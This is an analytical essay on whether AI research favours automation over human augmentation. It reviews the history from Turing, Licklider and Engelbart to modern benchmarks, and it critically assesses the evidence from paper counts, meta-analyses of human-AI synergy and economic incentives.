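# Automation and augmentation in AI research: the evidence for a bias and for its cost

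## What does the claim say, and what would show it to be true?

A machine automates a task when it does work that a person would otherwise do, and it augments a person who performs or thinks better with it than without it. Some computer scientists, economists and cognitive scientists argue that research on artificial intelligence (AI) is biased towards automation. They say researchers build and test AI systems mainly to work alone, and neglect what people could do and think with these systems. Critics answer that people can only benefit from machines that work well, so capability has to come first.

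The disagreement is easy to see in programming. Suppose someone asks a coding agent to build a personal website. An AI agent is a system that uses tools to carry out many steps with little human direction, and a coding agent is one that reads files, writes code, runs it and corrects it. A researcher could judge the agent by running automated tests on the finished code. Most coding-agent benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing systems, work this way, and the score is usually pass or fail. But a researcher could also watch the person who asked for the website and find out whether she got the site she had in mind, could change course halfway through, and can tell if the code is sound.

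*Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes four measures of what happens between an agent and its user: how closely the agent's version of the task matches the user's, how well the agent responds when the user intervenes, how often the user judges the output correctly, and how much the agent improves over repeated sessions. A pass-or-fail score on an isolated task records none of these. The paper reports that on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to real software, agents with high success rates still write longer patches than the reference solutions, which makes the patches harder to check. It also cites a 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, which found that 84% of developers used AI coding tools; nearly half did not trust the output, and two-thirds said that flawed solutions left them with more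 debugging. These answers show dissatisfaction, but they do not show that the same developers would have done better with tools from a research field with different priorities.

### Bias, crowding out and cost

Wang and colleagues write only about coding agents, and describe research on them as "fixated on autonomous task completion". Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, make the same criticism of AI evaluation as a whole. They write that machine-learning researchers conventionally count a problem as solved once a system working alone beats a human baseline, and they think this convention steers developers towards substitutes for people. Both groups wrote position papers, which argue mostly from other people's findings. Their case contains three claims that need separate evidence. The claim of bias is that AI research has a lasting tilt towards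 solo performance (what a system scores with no person taking part) in what it studies, funds and rewards. The claim of crowding out is that this tilt reduces work on human thinking. The claim of cost is that people end up with worse joint performance, weaker skills or poorer oversight of AI than a different balance of research would have given them.

To establish the bias, someone has to count papers, benchmarks and grants, sort them by whether a person takes part, and do so over enough years to rule out a passing fashion. The count has to include conferences on human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers. Researchers in that field have run experiments with users for decades, so a count that leaves them out will show a tilt largely because of what it excludes. Not every standalone test is evidence of bias, either. Kulveit and colleagues want to keep such tests, for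 self-driving cars among other things, but they object that the field treats the question these tests answer as the only one worth asking.

Chess research offers an example of such a count. Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, sorted 84 recent groups of studies on human and machine chess and found seven that tested whether people and machines complement each other. None of the 28 groups that involved large language models did so. They caution that a map like this shows where researchers have worked, and that a sparse area is not important merely because it is sparse. The same caution applies to every count of this kind.

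Crowding out requires more than an unequal count, because one line of work can outgrow another without harming it. If a field publishes 100 papers on automation and 50 on augmentation in one year, and 900 and 100 some years later, augmentation's share has fallen from a third to a tenth, but the number of augmentation papers has doubled. Evidence of crowding out would have to show people, money or computing power moving from one aim to the other, or give reason to think that there would have been, say, 200 augmentation papers instead of 100 without the boom in automation. Such evidence might come from a funding decision or a new leaderboard that changed the incentives of some groups but not of comparable ones. It is disputed whether the two aims compete at all, since a stronger model may also be a better tool.

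The cost of the bias is even harder to show, because it requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without the bias. Nobody can assign whole research fields to a different balance of aims, so the evidence has to come from smaller comparisons. The most convincing is a randomised trial, in which researchers assign people by chance to, for instance, a tool tuned to perform well on its own or one designed for joint work. Chance assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything else, so a difference larger than luck would produce can be attributed to the tool. Haupt and Brynjolfsson proposed in 2025 that the field adopt centaur evaluations. *UpBench* (2025) describes these as tests in which people and AI systems solve tasks jointly. Kulveit and colleagues note that the proposal includes randomised trials to measure the value of each change to the human-machine team.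 Weaker evidence, such as whether systems with higher solo scores reliably make better partners, would also help. If they did, the bias would do little harm to joint performance, though it could still affect people's skills.

Bias can therefore exist without crowding out and without cost. Solo tests are easy to run, while tests with people require ethical approval, recruitment and time. A field that measures what is easy to measure will tilt towards solo performance even if its members care about users. Research on human-computer interaction might still do well on its own budget, and users might gain from every stronger model.

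Harm can also arise without any bias in research. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that extended use of AI degrades the cognitive capacities people need to oversee it. If they are right, this counts against the present balance of research only if a different balance would have produced tools that degrade those capacities less.

Wang and colleagues answer three objections, two of which concern different parts of the claim. The first, that studies with people are too expensive to scale, might excuse the bias but is hardly evidence against it. They reply that simulated users can replace some of the real ones, though they concede that current simulators behave too uniformly and too cooperatively. The second, that capabilities should come first, is about whether the bias does harm. Its supporters appeal to the "Bitter Lesson", Rich Sutton's 2019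 argument that general methods running on more computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge of a domain. Wang and colleagues accept the value of scale but doubt that good collaborators will "emerge for free", and point to the step from GPT-3 to ChatGPT, which came from training on human preferences. The example shows that the training target matters, but a person's preference between two answers does not directly measure what that person can now do.

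Another objection is that AI will soon take over programming, so the study of collaboration serves a passing need. Wang and colleagues expect human effort to move from writing code to specifying and judging it. How much harm a bias against joint work could do depends on this forecast, because the bias matters less the sooner people have nothing useful to contribute. They also observe that nobody has properly examined the assumption that further gains in AI's solo performance bring proportional practical gains. This is a fair complaint, but the assumption may still be true.

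### Augmentation and synergy

Whether a person and a machine do "better together" depends on the comparison. Ciancarini and Pareschi write P(H) for the performance of the human alone, P(A) for that of the AI system alone, and P(H+A) for that of the two together. Then

$$\text{augmentation} = P(H+A) - P(H)$$

$$\text{synergy} = P(H+A) - \max\{P(H), P(A)\}$$

Automation leaves the person out, so the task yields P(A), and the gain from automating it is P(A) − P(H).

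Suppose a person working alone gets 70 cases out of 100 right, an AI system alone gets 85, and the pair gets 80. Augmentation is the pair's score minus the person's, or 80 − 70 = +10. Synergy is the pair's score minus the better of the two solo scores, or 80 − 85 = −5. Synergy is never larger than augmentation. The two are equal when the person alone does at least as well as the AI alone. When the AI does better, synergy is augmentation minus the gain from full automation, which here is 85 − 70 = 15 points.

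The measures can also move in opposite directions. If a new AI system scores 95 and the pair's score rises to 83, augmentation grows from +10 to +13 while synergy falls from −5 to −12. Depending on which measure they used, a developer and a critic could truthfully report the same upgrade as either a success or a failure for collaboration.

The distinction comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which describes an experiment that produced both patterns. Participants saw a case with an AI system's prediction and, in some conditions, a description of the system's accuracy on cases of that type. The task changed, while the interface, the participant pool and the AI system's accuracy stayed the same.

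| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Pair | Augmentation | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 70 | 85 | 80 | +10 | −5 |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55 | 73 | 69 | +14 | −4 |
| Classifying images of birds | 81 | 73 | 90 | +9 | +9 |

The machine helped people more with the hotel reviews than with the birds. Yet people and the machine together did worse than the machine alone on the reviews, and better than either alone on the birds. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the machine.

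The right measure depends on the alternative to the human-AI team. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that most people who talk about the promise of such teams have synergy in mind, because without it one would just use the human or the AI alone, whichever is better. Where law, ethics or safety rules out using the AI alone, augmentation is the right measure. Keeping a person in the loop may also justify losing a few points of average accuracy if that person catches the rare error that is very expensive. Many experiments with generative AI leave out the AI-alone condition, so their results cannot show whether there was synergy.

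Studies often report results in different units, such as percentages and error counts, which cannot be averaged directly. Researchers therefore convert each result into an effect size. Vaccaro and colleagues use Hedges' g, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual scores spread), with a small correction for bias. If scores in the invented example had a standard deviation of 20 points, augmentation would be g = 0.5 and synergy g = −0.25.

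A confidence interval expresses the uncertainty around such an estimate. Researchers calculate a 95% interval by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of every 100 repetitions of the study. Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments and found an average synergy of g = −0.23, with an interval from −0.39 to −0.07, which excludes zero. They also found clearly positive augmentation. They warn that these averages hold only for the tasks and set-ups that researchers chose to study. This matters here because a field with a bias in its choice of topics will also produce skewed evidence about the harm the bias does.

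### Ability with the tool and ability without it

Each of these scores describes a single point in time. A person's performance with the tool can differ from the ability that remains without it, and one can rise while the other falls.

Ciancarini and Pareschi discuss a case in which the remaining ability grew. Schut and colleagues extracted concepts from AlphaZero, a chess program of superhuman strength, and kept those that were teachable and absent from human play. They presented examples to four elite grandmasters, who then performed better without a machine. Four people are too few to estimate how large such gains usually are, but enough to show that a machine can leave a person more capable. Synergy is undefined for this experiment, because there is no score for the machine alone at teaching a human something.

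In the opposite case, measured augmentation rises because the person gets worse. If the pair still scores 80 after a year of the person relying on the machine, but the person now scores 60 alone instead of 70, a researcher who measures the baseline again will report augmentation of +20. That is twice the earlier figure, and the increase is due entirely to the person's decline. Researchers can distinguish this decline from progress only by repeatedly testing the person without the machine, starting before the person adopts it.

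Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, build such tests into their definitions. In cognitive amplification the pair outperforms both parties and the person's unaided ability holds steady or improves. In cognitive delegation the person hands over the reasoning, and unaided ability declines with prolonged use. Their Cognitive Amplification Index is synergy divided by the better of the two solo scores. In their own illustration a person diagnoses 70% of faults correctly, an AI system 80% and the pair 92%, which gives 0.12 / 0.80 = 0.15. For the pair at 80 the index is −5 / 85, or about −0.06. To follow ability over time they define a Human Cognitive Drift Rate,

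$$HCDR = \frac{Q_H(t_2) - Q_H(t_1)}{t_2 - t_1}$$

where $Q_H(t)$ is what the person scores at time t with the AI system switched off. A negative rate is the sign of delegation.

They also propose a Dependency Ratio, the AI system's solo score divided by the pair's score (0.80 / 0.92, or 0.87, for the fault-finders), and a Human Reliance Index, which is one minus that ratio. These are less useful than their names suggest, because when the AI is the stronger party, the Dependency Ratio follows from the amplification index alone. A researcher would have to observe the work to learn more about who did the thinking.

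Di Santi and Florida have tried the framework only in a computer simulation, with no human participants. They set their simulated workers to learn almost fifty times faster alone than with AI help, so the loss of skill among heavy users is an assumption of the model. Even in the simulation, the drift rate did not always distinguish heavy users from light ones. In one configuration it averaged −0.0004 for workers who delegated everything and +0.0001 for those who hardly used AI, with a spread of about 0.004 in both groups. This is probably because they measured it late in the run, when the delegators had little skill left to lose.

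Guest (2025), in *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?*, sorts technologies by how they relate to human thinking, regardless of how well they perform. Displacement is harmful and deskills people, who lose a skill or never acquire it. Enhancement is beneficial and teaches people something new, as the abacus does for mental arithmetic. Replacement is neutral and leaves human ability unchanged. The types can overlap, and Guest classifies an adult's pocket calculator as replacement in one place and enhancement in another. Guest counts essay writing with a language model, image generation and chatbot companionship as displacement.

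Under Guest's scheme, a tool that raises its user's score by 10 points can still be harmful, and the formulas for augmentation and synergy do not measure that harm. Guest goes further and wants researchers to stop treating benchmarks as meaningful. The scheme's weakness is that its labels build in a conclusion. It treats harm and deskilling as typical of displacement, so anyone who classifies language models as displacement has already assumed that they harm or deskill their users, which only tests of unaided writing could settle.

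Guest's discussion of the calculator is more persuasive, because the verdict depends on the user. An adult who can already add loses nothing important by using one, but a child who knows the symbols and hasn't yet learned to add may never learn. This is why primary schools keep calculators away from beginners. A finding that some AI tool does or does not weaken skill therefore means little unless the researcher specifies whose skill it was and whether they had it before they used the tool.

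## How did solo machine performance become the main measure of progress?

Since the first two decades of electronic computing, researchers have judged computers both by what they do alone and by what people can do with them. In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing described a contest in which a machine tries to pass for a person. In the early 1960s two Americans, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider and the engineer Douglas Engelbart, proposed building computers to help people think and judging them by how much better people thought.

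### A contest and a partnership

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?", which he considered too vague to discuss, with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then proposed that a machine take the man's part. The machine plays well if the interrogator is wrong as often as when the man played. Turing expected that in about fifty years, a computer with about a billion bits of storage would play well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes.

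People take part in this "imitation game" only as judges and rivals of the machine, and nobody solves a problem with its help. The game even penalises abilities that would make a machine a good partner, such as fast and accurate arithmetic. Turing saw that this would give the machine away, and he suggested that it should make deliberate mistakes. In one of his sample exchanges, the player pauses for about 30 seconds over 34957 + 70764 and answers 105621, which is 100 too low.

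To build such a machine, Turing proposed to start with a program as simple as a child's mind and educate it through rewards, punishments and instructions in language. The experimenter would try many versions and keep those that learned well. Turing hoped that machines would "eventually compete with men in all purely intellectual fields", and suggested starting either with chess or by giving a machine sense organs and teaching it to understand and speak English. He used the imitation game to ask whether any imaginable computer could play it well, not to track a research field's progress from year to year. Later AI research adopted only part of his idea, that the machine works without help and a person sets the standard.

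Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, began with how scientists spend their time. In 1957 he kept a record of his own working hours and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went into getting ready to think: finding information, plotting graphs, converting data. When he compared six experiments on how well people understand speech in noise, he took several hours to make the data comparable and a few seconds to read off the answer. He also noticed that he often chose problems by how much clerical work they required. He was the only subject and admitted that the sample was inadequate. His record could identify work that a computer might take over, but it didn't test whether handing over that work would improve his thinking.

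Licklider proposed a partnership in which people would set goals, form hypotheses and judge results, while the computer would turn hypotheses into models, test them against data, plot the graphs and handle routine work between decisions. The computers of 1960 could not do this, because a user had to formulate the whole problem before the machine could start, and Licklider wanted the computer to help with the formulation too. This required computers that many users could share at once, larger and better organised memories, more suitable programming languages, and better equipment for input and output. He contrasted the partnership with the large military control systems of his day, in which people mostly did the jobs that engineers had failed to automate.

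Licklider forecast augmentation when he predicted that the partnership would perform intellectual work "much more effectively than man alone can perform" it. Computers of the time could do little of this work unaided, so it made no difference whether one measured augmentation or synergy. The choice mattered only once machines began to beat people at the tasks being measured.

Licklider also conceded to AI enthusiasts that machines might one day outdo the brain at most kinds of thinking. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would do little militarily significant thinking alone before 1980. That left perhaps five years to develop the human-computer partnership and 15 to use it, though Licklider added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500". His case for augmentation therefore rested on an interim of unknown length. Someone who expects that interim to end soon can accept everything else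 he wrote and still prefer to work on automation.

*Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962), a report for the US Air Force, was more specific about method. Engelbart wanted to make people better able to approach, understand and solve complex problems. He treated a trained person and that person's tools, language and working methods as one system to improve, so a better computer was only one of several possible improvements. In his main illustration, an architect designs a building on a screen while a computer "clerk" does the calculations, such as working out that one window will reflect sunlight onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. Engelbart argued that people could build such systems without waiting for more intelligent computers.

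Engelbart recommended starting with computer programmers. They often worked alone on realistic problems and already used computers. The researchers were programmers themselves, so each improvement would speed up their later research. Programs were also easy to judge by "the rigorous test of 'Does it actually work?'" Engelbart would count the project a success if the new tools helped programmers build a working program to a given specification, or understand and repair an existing one, faster than they could without the tools.

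But he put off rigorous measurement. He had earlier favoured controlled experiments with trained subjects and careful records. In the 1962 report he proposed instead to have four to six people build tools for themselves, with only enough formal method to recognise an improvement and compare rival innovations. He thought real progress would be obvious, and if none appeared after a year or so, the group could bring in "more science". This was a sensible way to find large effects quickly. It also meant that the people who built the tools would judge them, and outsiders would have had little reason to trust a small group of enthusiasts who said they were working faster.

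Programming still attracts researchers for the reason Engelbart gave. Wang and colleagues observe that benchmark designers prefer automated tests because they are precise and reproducible. The same tests could score a programmer working with and without an agent, which is roughly what Engelbart had in mind. Automatic scoring makes it possible to leave the person out, which saves researchers a great deal of trouble, but it does not require them to do so.

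### Two fields with different backers

The two programmes could have grown into a single discipline. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who studied human problem-solving and wrote programs that imitated it, count as founders of both AI and human-computer interaction (HCI). In *AI and HCI*, Grudin (2009) tries to explain why the two fields stayed apart. Grudin, who had worked as an HCI researcher in several AI groups, calls his article a social history and acknowledges that any such history depends on its author's perspective.

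On his account, the separation began with the two fields' aims. AI researchers wanted to build a rival to human intelligence, and most of the early ones were mathematicians or logicians. John McCarthy, who named the field in the call for a 1956 workshop, later wrote that the goal was "to get away from studying human behavior" and to use computers to solve certain classes of problems. Theorem proving and board games suited this goal because a few exact rules define them. HCI researchers came largely from psychology and held that formal rules are not enough to design any complex interaction, so designers have to test an interface with people early and often.

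Money and equipment pushed the fields further apart. AI needed expensive machines, and its main sponsors were governments that could wait a long time for results. HCI, as practised at its leading conference, CHI, drew on companies that sold mass-market products and wanted quick returns. Research on users was also split into separate traditions. CHI researchers studied people who were free to ignore a program they disliked, and usually watched small groups to find major problems. When governments funded research on the usability of AI systems, the people studied were mostly trained staff who had to use the systems, and human factors specialists ran controlled experiments to detect small effects.

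In 1962 Licklider, who had proposed a partnership between people and computers, became director of the computing office at ARPA, the US defence department's research agency (later DARPA). The agency then gave AI what Grudin describes as extraordinary support. Funding for one project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) rose from $14 million in 1963 to more than $20 million a year by the late 1960s, in 2009 dollars. The agency also paid for shared computing and networks, which Licklider's partnership needed. But the researchers with the most ambitious plans had little interest in screen layouts and text editors. Marvin Minsky, a leading AI researcher, predicted in 1970 that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away. Anyone who believed him could expect intelligent machines to solve the remaining problems of interaction themselves.

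Grudin argues that AI and HCI competed for money and students, so HCI flourished when AI was out of favour. After the critical Lighthill Report of 1973, British funding for AI almost disappeared, and ARPA ended its large speech-understanding programme in 1975. Over the same period, HCI laboratories developed at Xerox, IBM and Bell Labs, and in 1982 researchers founded SIGCHI, the association behind the CHI conference. AI recovered in the 1980s, partly because a Japanese programme alarmed other governments. Funding for one American initiative reached $400 million a year in 1988. MCC, a research consortium set up during the boom, rejected some HCI proposals because they did not promise a tenfold gain in productivity. By the end of the decade, DARPA had spent $2 billion and had neither the autonomous vehicle nor the battlefield management system that researchers had promised. It cut funding,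 and attendance at the main American AI conference fell from 4,000–5,000 in 1986–88 to below 2,000 in 1991. Meanwhile, computer science departments hired HCI staff.

The pattern is suggestive, but HCI also advanced during the AI boom. Grudin himself credits the Macintosh, which succeeded commercially in 1985, with bringing computer scientists to CHI. Cheap personal computers may explain HCI's growth at least as well as AI's setbacks do. His better evidence of competition comes from the US National Science Foundation around 1990. AI researchers had lost their DARPA money, and much of the foundation's budget for human interaction went to AI topics instead. Another group persuaded a programme manager to redirect a significant part of the collaboration systems budget. In these cases money moved from one aim to the other, though Grudin relies on his own recollections and conversations and gives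 no grant records.

By then each field also had a low opinion of the other. In an opinion piece, Lieberman (2009) complained that HCI researchers regarded AI as unreliable, while AI researchers regarded interfaces as cosmetic. He thought both views were unjustified, but they probably affected what reviewers in each field counted as a contribution. In AI, a better algorithm was a result even if nobody had used it, while a study of users could look like work for another conference.

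Grudin expected the separation between AI and HCI to end because machine learning had begun to run on ordinary computers, HCI researchers were adopting its methods, and AI researchers were learning to care about usability. He may have been right about the techniques, but the complaint by Wang and colleagues seventeen years later suggests that the two fields still measured success differently.

### Shared datasets and automatic scores

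Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, date the decisive change within AI to the late 1980s. They combined interviews with computational analysis of the field's history. They argue that in the first decades, funders treated AI as a basic science and let researchers decide what counted as progress. When the results disappointed, the US government used benchmarking to steer the field towards measurable gains on tasks of military and commercial interest.

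In a standard benchmark, an organiser collects examples with known answers, such as recordings with transcripts, and divides them into two sets. Every group may train its system on the first set. The organiser withholds the answers to the second, runs each system on it and computes the error rates with the same formula. Funders can then see who is ahead without understanding how the systems work, and newcomers can show an advance without already having a reputation. Koch and Peterson credit this arrangement with much of the field's rapid progress. They also blame it for narrowing research, because unfamiliar ideas that score badly at first have trouble surviving when systems compete on accuracy.

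A score for a machine working alone is a practical measure of progress because it depends only on the system and the data. Anyone can rerun the test and get roughly the same result, and later systems can be tested on the same questions. When a person takes part, the result also depends on who they are, how much practice they have had and whether they have seen the question before. That makes the test harder to repeat, because the participants cannot be stored with the questions.

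Testing models with human partners takes far more effort than testing them alone, even in a modest comparison. Suppose researchers compare 20 models on 500 tasks. Alone, the models produce 10,000 answers, which a program marks. With human partners, someone has to attempt every task with every model. If each participant can do ten tasks before tiring, that takes 50 participants per model, or 1,000 in all, plus another 50 to measure what people do alone. Each model still gets only one attempt at each task, so differences between participants could easily be larger than differences between models. Adding a 21st model would take 50 more participants, but only one more run of the solo test.

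Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, gave the field a reason to be satisfied with this way of working. His 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" argues for general methods over built-in human knowledge, drawing on the history of computer chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In each case, built-in knowledge brought early gains, but general methods based on search and learning later overtook it.

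All four of his examples are tasks on which a machine can be scored alone, and his conclusion is about how to build a system, which leaves open what the system should be good at. If the joint performance of people and machines could be computed easily enough, general learning methods might well improve that too. The essay therefore gives little support to the view that joint work does not deserve study. It may still favour solo tasks in practice, because learning at a large scale needs millions of automatic scores, and people cannot score work at that rate.

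Michael Jordan, a statistician and machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, had argued for other goals a year earlier, in "Artificial Intelligence — The Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet" (2018). He separated "human-imitative AI" from intelligence augmentation, in which computation extends what people can remember, find out or communicate, and gave search engines and machine translation as examples. He added a third goal, intelligent infrastructure, meaning networks of data and devices that support activities such as transport and medicine. Jordan argued that success at imitating people is neither sufficient nor necessary for the other two. For example, a road system might improve more if vehicles were coordinated, much as in air traffic control, than if cars copied human drivers.

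Jordan's example of machine translation also complicates this history. It is one of the great successes of benchmarking, and although researchers score translation systems without a user, the systems help travellers read menus they otherwise couldn't. A solo score can measure progress towards augmentation when the person only needs the output, but it is much less informative when the person has to direct the system, check it or learn from it.

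### Why the pattern has lasted

History can explain how the habit began, but researchers could have dropped it since. The simplest reason they have not is that studies with people are expensive, as the arithmetic above shows. Expense cannot be the whole explanation, because HCI researchers run such studies routinely, and Vaccaro and colleagues found 106 experiments to pool. It explains why a team with a deadline chooses a solo benchmark, but not why AI as a field gives so much credit for results on the cheaper test. Koch and Peterson's history partly explains this, since funders chose benchmarks in order to have results that outsiders could compare.

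Past investment now adds to the difference in cost between studying solo performance and studying joint work. Wang and colleagues describe several projects that automatically generate programming tasks together with tests to mark them. As agents trained on these tasks improve, researchers need harder ones. Researchers have no comparable supply of material on joint work. Public collections of chatbot conversations exist, but open data on developers' conversations with coding systems are scarce, and those conversations depend on files, error messages and unwritten conventions that a general chat log does not contain. An academic group would have to collect this material before it could study cooperation.

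Constantinides and Quercia (2025), in *AI, Jobs, and the Automation Trap*, offer four explanations for what they see as the dominance of automation in AI patents. They support each with citations but do not test them against each other.

Their first explanation is that augmenting people is difficult. As evidence they cite a study of materials scientists by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, but MIT announced in May 2025 that it had no confidence in that paper, so it cannot support the point. A better example, which they describe elsewhere in the article, is a study by Agarwal and colleagues. It gave radiologists a diagnostic system that was at least as accurate as nearly two-thirds of them, yet the radiologists' diagnoses did not improve. They often overrode the system when it was confident and relied on it when it was uncertain, even where their own judgement was better. This shows that a system that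 performs well alone does not automatically help the people who use it. But difficulty alone is a weak explanation for neglect. Speech recognition and self-driving cars were also difficult, and researchers spent decades on them, with benchmarks and competitions to measure their progress.

Constantinides and Quercia also blame HCI's limited influence outside universities. They report that AI patents have cited 13.4% of papers from SIGCHI's venues, compared with 25% of those from fields such as computer vision. The gap fits their explanation, but it would also appear if companies had first decided to automate and then cited the research useful for automation. Patents are also a poor guide to HCI's influence, because a designer can adopt a principle from the literature without patenting anything. In Grudin's history, for example, the graphical interface began in research laboratories and became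 the normal way to use a computer.

Another possible explanation is the outlook of the people in charge. Men have filed most patents and receive most AI funding, and Constantinides and Quercia think this has favoured efficiency and control over the social side of work. Even if those facts are correct, they may not explain the choice between automation and augmentation. Licklider and Engelbart were men with American military funding, like many AI researchers, yet they proposed augmentation. Comparing men and women in the same field with similar funding would provide better evidence.

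Their last explanation is that companies want lower labour costs and quick returns, and automation offers both. This is partly plausible. An employer can estimate the value of automating a task by multiplying the hours saved by the hourly wage, but the value of better judgement or a deeper understanding of a problem is harder to put in a budget. But in Grudin's account of earlier decades, companies that wanted short-term returns supported HCI, while governments with long horizons paid for machines meant to work by themselves.

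The difference may depend on who buys the product. The mass-market products that shaped HCI had to appeal to people who would use the software themselves, and who pay for tools that make them more capable. An employer buying for a workforce can gain by needing fewer workers. Commercial pressure may therefore favour automation or augmentation, and sometimes both at once. Constantinides and Quercia themselves give GitHub Copilot, a commercial coding assistant, as an example of augmentation, but an employer might use the time it saves to hire fewer programmers.

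Tax rules can tilt the employer's choice further towards automation. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo argue in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020) that the United States taxes labour far more heavily than equipment and software, so firms automate more than is efficient. Suppose a firm can have a job done by a worker alone, by a worker with a software tool, or by software alone, and taxes add 25% to the cost of wages and 5% to the cost of software.

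| How the firm does the job | Cost before tax | Cost after tax |
|---|---|---|
| Worker alone | $120 in wages | $150.00 |
| Worker with a tool | $70 in wages + $30 for software = $100 | $119.00 |
| Software alone | $110 for software | $115.50 |

Before tax, the worker with the tool is the cheapest option. After tax, the firm saves $3.50 by removing the worker, although full automation uses more resources. Taxes can thus lead a firm to reject augmentation as well as unaided work, but they don't always. If the tool cost $20 instead of $30, the worker with the tool would cost $108.50 after tax and remain the cheapest option.

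The tax argument is about what firms buy, so it applies to research only if laboratories choose their topics with those purchases in mind. This is more likely in a company that sells AI than in a university department. The argument also fits the timing poorly, since Turing's contest and the benchmarks of the 1980s had nothing to do with employers' taxes. Taxes may strengthen an existing preference for automation, but they are unlikely to have created it. If they had a large effect on research, we would expect AI laboratories in countries with lower taxes on labour to give more attention to joint work between people and machines, other things being equal.

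### What developers say they are building

Some developers name automation as their goal. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines artificial general intelligence as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Like Turing's game, this definition compares a machine working alone with a person. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI gives a more specific target, an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

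Such statements are good evidence of a company's ambition but weaker evidence of what it does from day to day. OpenAI also sells ChatGPT, which people use to write, program and study, so it earns money from augmentation regardless of its charter. But a company that wants an automated researcher has to know how much research its systems can complete without help, and a solo test is the right way to measure that. Critics of the measure would therefore have to argue against the aim itself, or show that the company's customers need something else.

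Other companies have made collaboration part of their founding purpose. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by former OpenAI executive Mira Murati, said at its launch in February 2025 that it would build systems that work with people, and contrasted this with an exclusive focus on fully autonomous AI. Humans&, a start-up whose founders include former researchers from Anthropic and xAI, described itself in January 2026 as a "human-centric" laboratory that would use AI to strengthen cooperation among people. Both companies attracted investors, which counts against the idea that AI companies can raise money only by promising to replace labour.

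Their statements need the same caution as OpenAI's. A company can describe its products as partners and still choose between two versions of a model by their solo scores. Results for people working with and without its systems, of the kind Engelbart wanted from his programmers, would be stronger evidence. Thinking Machines Lab's first product, a service called Tinker announced in October 2025, lets customers adapt existing models to their own purposes, which could include training a model to work with their staff or to replace them.

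## What do counts of papers and patents show?

Companies' statements of purpose are a poor guide to what researchers actually do, so several groups have counted papers and patents instead. Each count needs a rule for telling automation from augmentation. The choice of rule matters at least as much as the size of the sample, and some of the largest counts used rules that measure something other than this distinction.

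### Papers on AI and its users

In March 2026, researchers posted a preprint on whether research into AI and its users was shifting from users' thinking towards autonomous machines. They selected papers tagged with both artificial intelligence and human-computer interaction in OpenAlex, an open index of scholarly work. They aimed for 2,000 papers from each year from 2023 to 2026 and collected about 8,000, finishing on 9 March 2026.

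BART-large-MNLI, a language model trained to estimate whether one statement follows from another, sorted the texts. Researchers don't have to give such a model any sorted examples first. They write a description of each category, and the model estimates how well each description follows from the text. One of the three descriptions used here was about efficiency, seamless interaction and less effort for the user. Another was about machine autonomy and AI agents. The third was about preserving human agency and critical thinking and preventing automation bias, which is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong.

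For each title and abstract, the model produced three probabilities that added up to 1. The researchers kept only the 1,223 papers with a probability above 0.7. Of those from early 2026, 67.3% fell under efficiency, 19.6% under machine autonomy and 13.1% under human agency, which was down from 19.1% in 2025. The researchers concluded that a surge of work on agents had suddenly suppressed work that defends human thinking, and they called for AI systems that deliberately slow their users down.

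Chance could almost explain a fall of this size. If the 1,223 papers divide evenly over the four years, each year has about 306, and the fall is from 58 papers on human agency to 40. The standard error of the difference between the two shares is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.191 \times 0.809}{306} + \frac{0.131 \times 0.869}{306}} \approx 0.0296$$

or about 3 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so it runs from about 0.2 to 11.8 points. That barely excludes zero. If the years were less even, with 400 papers from 2025 and 150 from 2026, the interval would run from −0.6 to 12.6 and include it. The researchers also describe 2025 as a brief surge, and a year that stands out as unusually high probably owes some of its height to luck. Some of the later fall would then have happened anyway.

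This calculation assumes that the program put every paper in the right category. The researchers acknowledge that no person had checked its labels, and they planned to have independent coders read a random sample of 200 papers for the next version. The check is important because the whole finding amounts to about 18 papers. For example, an experiment on how nurses supervise an AI agent is about human oversight, but the program might label it as machine autonomy because its abstract would mention agents often. If more researchers began to write about agents in 2026, its labels could show a decline in concern for human thinking when only the vocabulary had changed.

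The threshold does not solve this problem. It removed 85% of the papers and kept those whose abstracts most resemble one of the three descriptions. There is no reason to think they represent the rest. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, a paper that fits none of the descriptions well can still pass if it fits one much better than the others.

The categories also don't include augmentation. Software that lets an architect compare twice as many designs with less effort would augment the architect, but the program would probably classify it under efficiency. The 67.3% may therefore include much of the work that Licklider and Engelbart wanted. The 13.1% covers papers that explicitly defend human agency or warn about its loss, which is a much narrower subject than augmentation.

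The choice of years is also a problem. Data for 2026 end in early March, and the researchers say they took the most recent high-impact papers from each year. Papers a few weeks old have had no time to gather citations, so it is unclear how the researchers judged their impact. If they selected papers by recency, many of the 2025 papers came from the end of that year, and the comparison covers only a few months.

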